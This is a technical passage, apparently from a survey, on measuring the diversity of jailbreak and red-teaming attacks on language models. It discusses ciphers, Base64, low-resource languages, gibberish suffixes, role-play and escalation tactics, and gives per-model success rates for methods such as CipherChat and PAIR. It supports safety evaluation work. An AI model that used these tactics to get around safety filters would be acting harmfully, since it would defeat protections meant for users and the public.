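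Ball and colleagues then averaged the differences within each attack type to get one vector per type. These vectors had positive similarities with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Ball and colleagues also subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it answered attacks that had previously succeeded, including attacks of other types. In Vicuna 13B, twelve of the thirteen vectors reduced the success rate from 100% to below 4%, while a random vector of the same size reduced it only to 66%. They suggest that different types of attack may work through a similar internal mechanism. Attacks that form separate clusters could therefore exploit the same weakness in the target.

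## Ciphers, low-resource languages and meaningless suffixes

An embedding can reflect an attack's topic or tactic only if the embedding model can recover it from the text. An attacker can make this hard by putting the request in a cipher, translating it into a low-resource language (one with little text for training models), or adding a string of meaningless characters. The diversity score can then rise or fall sharply even though the topics and framing stay the same.

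### Mixed and uniform sets

Suppose an attacker has six rewordings of one question, and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The mean pairwise distance is 0.1 and the Vendi score is 1.52. The attacker then encodes three of them. If the encoded prompts still have a similarity of 0.9 to one another but only 0.1 to the plain ones, the similarity matrix is the same as Set A's, so the mean distance rises to 0.58 and the Vendi score to 2.66. If the attacker encodes the other three as well, both scores return to their original values.

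With many topics, a fully encoded set can score far below the plain one. Suppose plain prompts on different topics are 0.6 apart, encoded prompts are only 0.05 apart because the model can't detect their topics, and a plain prompt is 0.9 from an encoded one. In a large set, the mean distance depends on how many prompts the attacker encodes:

| Share of prompts encoded | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
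|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Adding a few encoded prompts to a set of plain ones raises the mean distance between prompts if the encoded prompts are further from the plain prompts than the plain prompts are from one another. This inflation is most likely when the set covers a single topic, because plain prompts on the same topic lie close together.

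### Encoded text

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer divides it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A string usually gets its own token only if it was common in the tokenizer's training data, so encoded text breaks into short fragments. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), GPT-4o's tokenizer divides a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, but into 294 after a cipher shifts every letter by three places. Zychlinski and Kainan also encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, and the average number of characters per token was enough to distinguish encoded from plain prompts with over 99% accuracy.

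These results concern tokens, not embeddings, but they suggest two problems for a diversity score. The embedding model receives fragments that rarely occurred together in its training data, so it has little basis for placing the prompt near others on the same topic. The prompt also has more than twice as many tokens, so a long prompt is more likely to exceed the model's maximum length and have its end cut off.

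How much of the topic is preserved probably depends on the encoding. Replacing a few letters with digits leaves parts of many words intact, whereas Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols, leaves no recognisable words.

### Low-resource languages

An ideal multilingual embedding model would give a sentence and its translation almost the same embedding. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how closely embeddings from Llama 2 7B, a general language model not trained to produce embeddings, meet this ideal. They used 1,500 sentences in 18 languages and compared each sentence with a translation and with an unrelated sentence in its own language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of comparisons. On average, translations were 85.6% as far away as unrelated sentences. With such a model, ten translations of one attack could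 score almost as high on diversity as ten unrelated prompts in one language.

Red-team prompts can show the same pattern. *CREST* (2025), a study of multilingual safety filters, embedded translations of one set of harmful prompts with XLM-R, a multilingual language model. In a plot covering 11 languages, the prompts formed two clusters, with related languages grouped together. A diversity measure that counts clusters would have counted two kinds of attack, although the prompts differed only in language.

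Mixing languages may matter much less with a model trained for embedding, if the model covers those languages well. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) computed the average embedding of 10,000 English Wikipedia sentences under multilingual-e5-large-instruct, then added the same number from each of nine other major languages. The length of the average embedding fell only from 0.850 to 0.843. If the embeddings have length 1, this means the mean pairwise cosine distance rose from about 0.28 to 0.29.

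That result may not extend to smaller languages. *SEA-BED* (Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model on tasks in ten Southeast Asian languages. The model averaged 84.6 for Malay but 69.4 for Tetum, which is spoken in East Timor. The two languages had different test datasets, so the comparison is rough.

Prompts written entirely in a low-resource language may also have embeddings that are close together. *Stop Jostling* (2026) found that training a language model tends to push the embeddings of low-resource languages' tokens in the same direction, which could make the embeddings of whole prompts similar too.

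High similarity between translations does not by itself show that a model represents a language well. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) found similarities near 0.9 between English and every other language it tested in the middle layers of two multilingual models, even for languages that the models translated poorly. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) found nearly perfect similarity under XLM-R both for translated pairs and for randomly shuffled pairs, and the same result with a model that had random weights.

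A better check is the cosine gap, which *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) defines as the mean similarity of translated pairs minus the mean similarity of all pairs across the two languages. If those means are 0.90 and 0.88, the gap is only 0.02, so the model's embeddings barely separate translations from unrelated sentences.

The same check could work for encoded prompts if each one has a known plain version. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) used fixed rules to turn each of 300 plain requests into six variants, a design that would suit this check. A gap near zero for an encoding would mean that the embedding model can't match the encoded prompts to their topics, so a diversity score couldn't reflect those topics either.

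### Meaningless suffixes

Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, measured the effect of meaningless text by inserting Lorem Ipsum placeholder text into documents such as reviews and essays. They grouped the embedding models by how each represents word order. The table shows the average similarity between the original and altered documents when the insertion equalled 20% of the total content.

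| Method of representing word order | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary positions | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Linear biases | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Longer insertions lowered the similarity further. Filler placed at the end, where a suffix goes, moved the embedding by at most 0.037. In Song and colleagues' data, two attacks with the same topic and tactic were about 0.3 apart, although those distances were measured with different embedding models. A short suffix would therefore usually change a prompt's embedding much less than an ordinary rewording does.

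Suppose an attacker repeats one prompt 100 times with a different suffix each time. Each suffixed prompt has a similarity of 0.963 to the original, and each suffix shifts the embedding in a direction perpendicular to the original and to the other shifts. Any two of the suffixed prompts then have a similarity of 0.963² = 0.927. The mean distance between prompts is 0.07 instead of 0, and the Vendi score is 1.80 instead of 1. If the attacker used the same suffix every time, the texts would be identical and neither score would rise.

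A near-duplicate filter with a threshold of 0.75 would still keep only one of the 100 prompts. The others would pass only if each suffix lowered its prompt's similarity to the original below √0.75, or about 0.87, which would probably take much longer suffixes. Random characters might also have a different effect from Lorem Ipsum, which resembles Latin prose.

### OpenRT's diversity figures

If unreadable text always inflated diversity, attacks in cipher would score high. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, found the opposite when they ran a large collection of attack methods against GPT-5.2:

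| Method | Approach | Diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | several agents evolve new attacks | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| X-Teaming | several agents plan a conversation | 0.795 | 75.5% |
| PAIR | a language model revises its attacks | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| Crescendo | a conversation steers the target gradually | 0.766 | 32.5% |
| CodeAttack | the request is placed inside code | 0.108 | 22.0% |
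| SeqAR | an automated search optimises the prompt | 0.087 | 25.0% |
| CipherChat | the request is in cipher | 0.055 | 14.5% |

The diversity score is the mean cosine distance between pairs of successful prompts, including pairs on different topics. Wang and colleagues used text-embedding-3-large for attacks that need a similarity measure, but they don't say whether they also used it for the diversity score. If they did, differences between the benchmark's topics probably account for much of the high scores. Under that model, Song and colleagues' attacks that used the same tactic on different topics were about 0.6 apart.

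CipherChat's prompts also covered different requests, yet they scored low on diversity. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to a deterministic transformation that produces structurally similar prompts. Determinism alone doesn't explain the score, because a deterministic cipher still turns different requests into different texts. Either the embedding model could not recover the topics from the cipher, or the same instructions surrounded every request and dominated the embeddings.

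SeqAR's result makes the second explanation plausible, because its prompts scored almost as low as CipherChat's without any cipher. They were fluent, with a perplexity of only 4.18 (perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model). To separate the two explanations, a researcher could score the encoded requests without the surrounding instructions, and the plain requests with them.

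Some of the figures also don't fit the printed formula. Every success rate is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 requests per method, so CipherChat's score would be based on 29 successful prompts. Rainbow Teaming's rate of 0.5% would mean one success, which leaves no pair to compare, yet Wang and colleagues report a diversity below 0.001 and conclude that its prompts were virtually identical. HADES, a method that uses images, has a diversity of 0.604 despite a success rate of 0%. Some scores must therefore include unsuccessful prompts or come from different runs, and small differences between methods mean little.

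### Meaningless text as a source of reward

When an attacker's training reward includes a diversity score, meaningless text can become an easy way to increase the reward. Hong and colleagues' reward, which Zhao and colleagues write out in full, increases with unpredictable word choice, new phrases and distance from earlier attacks. Random characters can raise all three without making the attack more successful.

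Hong and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty based on a gibberish classifier. Another penalty, which kept the attacker close to its original language model, presumably also favoured fluent text. But the gibberish penalty had a fixed weight, so gibberish could still raise the attacker's reward if the gain in diversity was larger than the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with a constraint that limits the attacker's average gibberish score. Training increases the weight of the gibberish penalty while the average exceeds the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, an attacker could still write some gibberish if the rest of its attacks were fluent enough.

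Beutel and colleagues' length penalty discourages padding in any language, but it also discourages long tactics, such as detailed stories. Their method of subtracting the goals does not solve the padding problem, because most of the filler's effect on the embedding remains.

A gibberish classifier may also mistake ciphers or unfamiliar languages for gibberish. An attacker trained with such a classifier would then be unlikely to find attacks that use them, even if the target were vulnerable to them.

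### Should a cipher or a language count as a tactic?

A cipher disguises a request whatever its topic, so it fits the definition of a tactic. Wang and colleagues likewise list ciphers and low-resource languages among their attack strategies. Their success rates give a practical reason for including both, because targets respond to them differently:

| Target model | CipherChat | Low-resource languages | PAIR |
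|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.5% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0% | 2.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 72.5% |

A test of Claude Haiku 4.5 that used only PAIR would have missed the higher success rate of ciphers. But counting every cipher separately would exaggerate variety. A letter-shifting cipher has 25 versions for the English alphabet, and a target that can decode one may well be able to decode the others. Counting them as one tactic makes more sense unless the target responds to them differently.

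Languages are harder to classify because people don't always use them to disguise a request. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Tetum may simply speak it. A developer with users in East Timor needs to test every harmful topic in Tetum, even if the translations add no new way of framing a request. Labeling each attack's language and encoding separately from its topic and framing is therefore clearer. The 1,800 variants in the *Quad-State* design contain at most 300 topics and six transformations.

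A tester can check whether a meaningless suffix contributes to an attack by running the attack again without it. If the success rate stays the same, the suffix is padding and should not add to the diversity score. If it falls, the suffix is part of how the attack works. Zhao and colleagues note that some adversarial attacks rely on sequences of illegible tokens, so text that looks meaningless to a person can still affect the target model.

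### Decoding, filtering and separate scores

A tester can decode or translate prompts before computing embeddings. Base64 can be decoded exactly, so the score then reflects the underlying requests. But an encoded prompt and its plain version become the same text, so the score no longer reflects differences in encoding. Translation is less exact and is likely to be worst for the languages that embedding models also handle poorly. Translating everything with one model could also make the wording more uniform.

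Another option is to remove information about which language a sentence is in from the embeddings. Lin and colleagues took the model's internal representations of each sentence's translations and subtracted their average from each one. They found the 14 directions in which these differences varied most across 15 languages and removed those directions inside the model. This raised the score on one test of matching sentences with their translations from 44 to 97 out of 100. Removing random directions instead lowered the score slightly.

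Erasing language from embeddings does not always help. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, used LEACE to erase language from the final text embeddings of two multilingual image-and-text models. In one model, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the language fell from 99.8% to about chance, but the share of images matched to the correct caption in low-resource languages barely changed, from 44.1% to 43.0%. When they instead took the internal representation of each Swahili caption three layers before the output and replaced it with that of its English counterpart, the share rose from 22.1% to 69.1%. Much of the problem in that model arose before the final embedding, so erasing language from that embedding could not restore the missing meaning.

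Filtering by fluency removes padding but can also remove attacks that work. FlipAttack, which scrambles text, had a high perplexity of 412 in Wang and colleagues' tests but succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 68.5% of cases. The filter can also let encoded text through. In Zychlinski and Kainan's tests, perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded from plain prompts. Characters per token worked much better for English, but it did not reliably separate encoded text from Chinese and Arabic until they added a second tokenizer.

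It helps to score each encoding or language separately, so that the distance between plain and transformed prompts doesn't inflate the result. However, this makes the groups smaller and gives no overall score. The embedding model may still be unable to distinguish topics within a group, so a low score for encoded prompts isn't good evidence that the requests are alike.

One option is to count each transformation once. The count is easy to interpret and does not depend on the embedding model. But it doesn't reflect how different the transformations are or how often the attacker uses each one. Combinations are also awkward to count, because a role-play in Base64 differs from both a plain role-play and a plain Base64 prompt.

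For a test suite, the best compromise is usually to decode any text that can be decoded exactly, compute diversity on the plain text, and list each encoding and language in a separate table with its number of attacks and success rate. Attacks in a poorly covered language need labels from people who know that language, because diversity scores computed from the original text or a machine translation are unreliable.

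## Language-model judges of whether two attacks use different tactics

A tactic judge is a language model used to name the tactics in attacks or to decide whether two attacks use different tactics. It can recognize that a role-play about fraud and a role-play about theft use the same tactic, while an embedding model might place them far apart because their topics differ. It can also follow an instruction to ignore wording. But its answers depend on how the researcher words the question and are sometimes wrong.

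### Three ways to ask

When the list of tactics is fixed, the judge receives one attack with each tactic's name and definition, and returns every tactic the attack uses. The researcher can then count the distinct labels in a set of attacks, or compute an effective number from the labels' shares, as for clusters. If attacks can have several labels, the researcher must also decide whether each label counts in full or an attack's labels split one vote.

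In a pairwise design, the judge receives two attacks and a description of what counts as a different tactic, and returns "same" or "different". The simplest score is the share of pairs labeled "different". This is a mean pairwise distance in which every distance is 0 or 1, so it too levels off as tactics are added. A set of 100 attacks scores 0.91 when divided equally among ten tactics and 0.96 when divided equally among twenty.

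The third option is to let the judge describe each attack's tactics in its own words. The researcher then has to merge different names for the same tactic, either with another prompt or by comparing embeddings. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used embeddings to merge GPT-4's descriptions. This option can pick up tactics that nobody has listed, but merging needs a threshold or a second judge.

### Why pairwise verdicts may not give a count

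Suppose attack A is a role-play, attack C makes a false claim of authority, and attack B does both. If the question is whether two attacks share a tactic, a judge that makes no mistakes matches A with B and B with C, but finds A and C different. The researcher can turn these three verdicts, or the labels behind them, into several counts:

| What the researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Groups of linked attacks | 1 |
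| Fewest groups in which every pair matches | 2 |
| Largest set of attacks that all differ from one another | 2 |
| Distinct tactics | 2 |
| Distinct combinations of tactics | 3 |

The second count also leaves open whether B belongs with A or with C. The judge calls 1/3 of the pairs different. If it were asked instead whether two attacks use exactly the same tactics, all three pairs would differ, so the share would be 1 and every way of grouping the attacks would give three groups.

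The Vendi score can't be computed when a judge matches attack A with B and B with C, but not A with C. With 1 for a match and 0 for a difference, the similarity matrix has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). One of its eigenvalues is −0.41, and the Vendi score requires all of them to be nonnegative.

The share of pairs that the judge calls different can always be computed, but it does not show how many tactics there are. A researcher who wants a count is better off asking for tactic labels.

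### The number of calls

Labelling takes one call per attack, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attacks. In the last row, m is the number of different names the judge produces, here 50 for the smaller set and 200 for the larger.

| Design | Calls for n attacks | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | n | 100 | 1,000 |
| All pairs, in one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
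| All pairs, in both orders | n(n − 1) | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Free naming, then all pairs of names | n + m(m − 1)/2 | 1,325 | 20,900 |

A random sample of pairs is enough to estimate the share that the judge labels different. With 400 pairs that have no attacks in common, the standard error is at most 0.025, however large the full set is. Counting the tactics takes more comparisons. One shortcut is to compare each attack with only one example of every tactic found so far, which takes at most 20,000 calls to the judge for 1,000 attacks and 20 tactics. The count then depends on the order of the attacks, as it does with a near-duplicate filter.

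A team with many labelled pairs could also train a small classifier to compare attacks with little compute. The classifier would learn whatever distinctions the labellers drew, and it might fail on attackers unlike those in its training data.

### Turn-by-turn labels in CoFiBreak

Song and colleagues use two lists of tactics, a short one to train CoFiBreak and a long one to evaluate it. The short list has seven tactics, including gradual escalation, role and scene manipulation, and obfuscation or encoding. GPT-4.1-mini receives all the attacker's turns in one call and decides separately for each tactic whether each turn uses it. A turn can have several labels or none.

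Every label must come with a quotation of at least 15 characters from the turn it describes. Song and colleagues discarded any label whose quotation did not appear in that turn, which removed 0.7% to 1.7% of the labels. This check catches invented quotations, but a label can still be wrong even when its quotation is real.

In their worked example, a five-turn conversation receives two labels for gradual escalation and one for each of three other tactics, while its second turn receives none. The tactics' shares of the labels are therefore 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. These shares have an entropy of 1.33, which gives an effective number of 3.8 tactics.

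The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same topic, and each attack earns the reward

R = −Σ pₖ ln p̄ₖ − 0.3 × (−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of tactic k in this attack and p̄ₖ is its average share in the group. The first term is large for tactics that the rest of the group neglects. If three attacks use only role-play and a fourth uses only a change of format, the first three earn −ln 0.75 = 0.29 and the fourth earns −ln 0.25 = 1.39. The second term is a penalty for mixing tactics, which comes to 0.40 for the conversation above. Only attacks that pass a threshold for effectiveness enter the calculation, so an unusual attack that fails earns nothing for being unusual.

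A group contains 28 attacks, so labelling it takes at most 28 calls, while comparing every pair would take 378. Song and colleagues estimate that the labels and embeddings cost about $24 per training run. In their 30-topic test, removing the tactic reward lowered within-topic embedding diversity from 0.259 to 0.235 and first-attempt success from 66.7% to 57.3%, so in that test the reward increased variety without reducing success.

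For the evaluation, they used the full Déjà Vu list, which has 397 entries. An embedding model first picks the 20 entries closest to each turn, and GPT-4o-mini then selects those that apply, again with quotations. Each tactic counts once per successful conversation. Song and colleagues compared attackers by rarefaction, averaging over 80 random orderings of the successes. They set CoFiBreak against SEMA, the strongest of the other attackers, whose training rewards only success. At equal numbers of successes on HarmBench, CoFiBreak had used more distinct tactics against all three targets:

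| Target model | CoFiBreak's distinct tactics as a multiple of SEMA's |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 |

The separate list makes it less likely that CoFiBreak merely learned to trigger the seven labels from its training. But some of the 397 entries describe a topic more than a tactic, such as requests for suppliers of illicit goods or undisguised requests for illicit guidance. An attacker that succeeds on more topics could collect more such labels. That probably isn't the main explanation for the gap between the two attackers, because the gap was widest against Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded at least once on nearly the same share of topics (89.9% for CoFiBreak and 87.4% for SEMA).

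Labelling errors are harder to rule out, because even a few can add many tactics to a count. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 successful conversations with three labels each, 5% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the 397 entries on the list. Those 150 wrong labels would cover about 125 entries. Song and colleagues report no comparison of their labels with human ones, so the error rate is unknown. However, such errors would inflate both attackers' counts, and would more likely shrink the ratio between them than create it.

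Turn-by-turn labels can also miss what whole conversations have in common. Song and colleagues print four CoFiBreak attacks that worked on four different targets. In all four, the user first claims to be writing a story, an essay or a paper, and in three the user then asks what a term means. Four chosen examples are not a fair sample, but a reader might well say they follow the same script, even if their turns were labeled differently.

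### A grid and a tree of tactics

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* makes the labels part of the training goal. It pairs 14 risk categories, taken from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, with attack styles such as role-play and slang. It then trains several specialised attackers, rewarding them for producing particular combinations of category and style. The paper reports 27.6% better coverage of these combinations than earlier methods. Some advantage is expected, since the earlier methods were not trained on these combinations.

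The grid records topic and tactic separately, but total coverage combines them. An attacker that uses one style in five risk categories fills five cells, and so does one that uses five styles in one category. Counting the filled rows and columns separately would distinguish the two.

In *TreeTeaming*, Li, Li and Shao (2026) use a language model to invent tactics for attacking models that accept images as well as text. Their system arranges the tactics in a tree, with broad categories as branches and specific tactics as leaves. It stops at 15 tactics, so counting them would reveal little about their diversity. When Li and colleagues replaced the tree with an unstructured list with the same limit, an entropy score based on embeddings of the tactics fell from 2.705 to 2.538 with GPT-4o as the target. They found that many tactics from the unstructured version were small variations on existing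 ones.

Li and colleagues note that another system, AutoDAN-Turbo, reports the total number of tactics it found. They prefer scores based on embedding distance because a count ignores how much the tactics differ from one another. They acknowledge that their scores cover only the text, not the images.

### How often the judge is right

The closest test of a pairwise judge comes from mathematics. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-14B whether two solutions to a problem used different approaches. The judge received the problem, both solutions and summaries of their steps. It was instructed to ignore differences in notation or in the order of calculations, and to count differences such as coordinate geometry versus vector analysis. People had selected 100 pairs of solutions, half with the same approach and half with different ones.

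| | Judge: different | Judge: same |
|---|---|---|
| **People: different** | 41 | 9 |
| **People: same** | 13 | 37 |

The judge agreed with people on 78% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.5, so κ is 0.56, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The judge called 82% of the different pairs different, but also 26% of the same pairs. If t is the true share of different pairs in a set, the judge will on average report

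0.26 + (0.82 − 0.26)t = 0.26 + 0.56t

With these error rates, an attacker that used the same tactic in every attack would score 0.26 instead of 0, and one that never repeated a tactic would score 0.82 instead of 1.

Ju and colleagues used this judge to compare ways of picking the two most different solutions to a problem. The judge labelled the chosen pair as different for 27% of problems when the choice was random, 40% when it was based on distances between embeddings of the full solutions, and 53% when it was based on the measure the paper is named after. Solving the equation for t changes these figures to 2%, 25% and 48%, which keeps the ranking but puts random choice close to zero. This correction is rough because the 26% comes from only 50 pairs (its 95% interval runs from about 16% to 40%) and people may have selected unusually clear cases.

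The paper's own measure combines a language model with embeddings. The model reduces each solution to a short list of steps. For each step in the shorter list, the measure finds the distance to the nearest step in the longer list, and it averages these distances. In one example, two solutions find the constant term of a polynomial, one by expanding everything and the other by multiplying only the constants. The distance between the full texts was 0.015, which was ordinary for that data. The step-based distance was 0.259, which was greater than for 87% of pairs.

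A researcher could apply the same method to lists of tactics, but the problem with attacks A, B and C would remain. B contains every tactic in A and every tactic in C, so its distance to each would be zero, while the distance between A and C would still be greater than zero.

Errors distort a count of tactics more than they distort the share of pairs judged different. Suppose an attacker uses two tactics ten times each, and the judge makes independent errors at the rates above. It would wrongly match about 18 of the 100 pairs across the two tactics. A single wrong match links the two groups, so counting linked groups would almost always give one tactic. Counting the attacks in the largest set judged to all differ from one another tends to give too many tactics. With 20 attacks that all use the same tactic, this method would usually find three or four.

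Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge an easier question, whether an attack uses the tactic it was written to use. The model agreed with one annotator on 91% of 200 attacks. But the annotator found that 173 of the attacks used the intended tactic, so approving every attack would have given 86.5% agreement. The model flagged only 12 of the 27 attacks that didn't use the intended tactic, and its kappa with the annotator was 0.53.

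Because only one annotator labeled the tactics, we can't tell how much people would have agreed about them. Li and colleagues used three annotators to judge whether responses were harmful, and the three agreed closely (kappa = 0.81). Tactics may be harder to agree on, since one attack can use several and the boundaries between them are less familiar.

### Grouping by equivalence

Pairwise verdicts are easier to turn into a count when every item belongs to exactly one kind. For example, a judge can group short answers to a factual question by meaning. The entropy of the group shares then gives an effective number of meanings, as it does for clusters. That number is 4.1 for the 15 answers in the example from Vipulanandan and colleagues.

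Without the grouping, entropy also counts differences in wording. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) calculate an effective number of complete outputs from a model's word-by-word probabilities, counting two paraphrases as two outputs. They found that after fine-tuning, a model's uncertainty per token correlated nearly three times as strongly with the diversity of meaning in its outputs. The same amount of variety in wording can therefore correspond to different amounts of variety in meaning.

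A researcher could get groups that don't overlap by asking the judge for one main tactic per attack. But the judge would then have to label Attack B as either a role-play or a claim of authority, and the labels would no longer show that the attacker combines the two.

### Who sets the level of detail?

The main objection to tactic judges is that the researcher's prompt or list determines how many tactics there are to find. Song and colleagues provide a test of this. They grouped the 397 entries into shorter lists and counted the distinct tactics in each conversation again:

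| Attacker | 397 entries | 60 | 30 | 20 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 3.07 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 2.25 | 1.87 |
| TROJail | 2.91 | 2.39 | 2.21 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| SEMA | 2.67 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

The order of the top two attackers depends on the list of tactics. CoFiBreak leads when the list has 397 or 20 entries, and TROJail leads when it has 60, 30 or 7. Some counts rise when the list shrinks from 30 entries to 20, so the shorter list must group tactics differently, not just merge entries of the longer one. AutoDAN-Turbo is far behind on every list. It also writes single messages, which give the judge less text in which to find tactics.

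Defenders of tactic judges can reply that the choice of tactics is at least explicit. A critic can read the list, object to an entry and repeat the analysis without it. An embedding model also makes finer distinctions among some kinds of text than others, but nobody can identify those distinctions by inspecting the model.

The reply works for comparing two attackers under the same list and the same judge. It is a weaker defence of any single count, because publishing the list doesn't reveal how the model applies it. A new version of the judge might apply the same definitions differently. Written instructions can also be muddled. In their prompt, Ju and colleagues told the judge to assume that the solutions share a high-level strategy, then defined "different" as a difference in high-level strategy.

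Song and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list also can't take in new tactics as they emerge. A new tactic will get no label or a wrong one, so the list should include an "other" option with room for a description. If the judge uses this option for 3% of attacks, the list probably fits, but at 30% it needs revision before anyone compares counts.

Reporting results for both a short and a long list also helps. If two attackers swap ranks between the lists, the data don't show which uses more tactics.

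### A validation study

A team comparing two attackers with a pairwise judge could validate the judge on 400 pairs, 200 from each attacker. Both attacks in a pair should have the same topic, so that topic can't influence the answer, and no attack should appear in more than one pair. Each attacker's pairs should include 100 that the judge called the same and 100 that it called different, because a random sample might contain too few matches to measure the judge's errors on them well.

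Three people who know red-teaming would then label every pair without seeing the judge's verdict or the attacker's name. They should use the same written definition as the judge and be able to answer "can't tell". The team could also include some pairs made of an attack and a light rewording of it, which everyone should label as the same tactic.

The results allow a correction for each attacker. Suppose the judge calls 60% of an attacker's pairs different. The majority of the three people agrees on 90% of the sampled pairs with that verdict, but also finds a difference in 20% of the pairs that the judge called the same. The corrected share is

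0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

With 100 pairs for each verdict, the 95% margin is about five percentage points. Each attacker needs its own correction, because if the judge more often mistakes one attacker's rewordings for different tactics, the two scores could differ even when both attackers vary their tactics equally.

Krippendorff's alpha is a suitable measure of agreement because it handles several labellers and missing answers. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The team should first weight the sampled pairs to match the judge's real proportions of "same" and "different". It can then calculate alpha among the three people, and again with the judge in place of each person in turn. A reasonable standard, fixed in advance, is that the average alpha with the judge should be no more than 0.1 below the alpha for people alone. If the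 people reach only 0.4, the team needs to rewrite the definition of a tactic before it can interpret the judge's score.

Two further checks need no human labels. The team should run every sampled pair in both orders, because a judge's verdict can depend on which attack comes first. The team should also repeat one of the orders, because some verdicts will change by chance alone.

The judge may also refuse to answer because the attacks contain harmful requests. Leaving those pairs out could distort the comparison if the judge refuses blunt attacks more often than disguised ones. The team can instead calculate the score twice, counting every refusal as "same" the first time and as "different" the second. If the judge refuses 5% of the pairs, the two results will be five percentage points apart.

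A judge that works from a list of tactics needs a separate check for each one, because good agreement on common tactics can hide poor agreement on rare ones. If each check covers 50 attacks with the label and 50 without it, each human labeller must make 700 decisions for a list of seven tactics and 39,700 for a list of 397. A team with a long list can therefore realistically check only the most common labels and a random sample of the rest.

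## Conversations and agent trajectories

Many attacks run over several messages, and an AI agent can take dozens of steps in a single attack. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run: its messages, tool calls, tool results and final state. Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score both require a similarity between every pair of items, so a researcher has to decide how to compare two long records before applying either measure to conversations or trajectories.

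### One embedding for the whole record

The simplest approach is to join everything into one text and embed it, but a long record can exceed the embedding model's length limit. The MiniLM model that Song and colleagues use for their diversity scores keeps 256 tokens by default, Tava's BGE model keeps 512, and text-embedding-3-large keeps about 8,000. Tava's attacks should fit because he excluded any of 1,500 characters or more, but whole conversations are often too long. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its multi-turn attacker's successful attacks averaged between 1,647 and 5,330 tokens, depending on the target model. The MiniLM model would keep roughly the first 5% to 16% of such a record. These attacks start on neutral subjects and move towards the harmful request, so the embedding would usually miss the request.

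Embedding the record in pieces and averaging the embeddings avoids truncating it, but the average does not depend on the order of the pieces. A conversation that builds slowly to a request could have the same average embedding as one that opens with the request and then moves away from it.

Text that every record shares is another problem. An agent's trajectory may begin with a long system prompt, and every scan of the same server returns nearly the same output. Suppose this shared text makes up 90% of each record, and the agent's own actions, which make up the rest, are at right angles from one run to the next. If the embedding is a weighted average of the two parts, the similarity between two runs is

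0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81/0.82 = 0.988

The runs are only 0.012 apart, although the distance between their actions is 1. Conversely, tool output that contains random identifiers or long error messages may place two runs with identical actions far apart.

### Other ways to represent a record

Each alternative keeps some of the record and gives up the rest:

| Representation | What it keeps | What it loses |
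|---|---|---|
| Attacker's messages, joined and embedded | The attacker's wording | The target's replies, and much of the order |
| Messages compared turn by turn | The position of each message | Likeness between conversations that are one turn out of step |
| Messages aligned in sequence | The order, with allowance for extra messages | The target's replies, unless they are aligned too |
| Embedded summary | The main events | Wording, minor steps and possibly the order |
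| Sequence of labelled actions | The kind of each step and the order | How the attacker carried out each step |

To compute CoFiBreak's training reward, Song and colleagues join the attacker's messages, leave out the target's replies, and embed the result with text-embedding-3-large. The attacker can write at most 500 tokens, so this model doesn't cut off any text. MiniLM could cut off the last messages of a long attack, but for evaluation they use it to embed each message separately.

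A summary brings a trajectory within the embedding model's length limit and can leave out the system prompt and routine tool output. But the model writing the summaries may describe different trajectories in the same stock phrases, or omit the unusual step that made a trajectory interesting. Summarising the same trajectory several times gives a baseline for judging distances between trajectories. If two summaries of one trajectory are 0.15 apart, a distance of 0.2 between two trajectories is weak evidence that they differ.

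A measure that breaks records into steps may still ignore the order of those steps. Ju and colleagues' step-based distance, for example, would be zero between a solution and the same steps in reverse order, because each step can match a step anywhere in the other solution.

### Aligning two conversations

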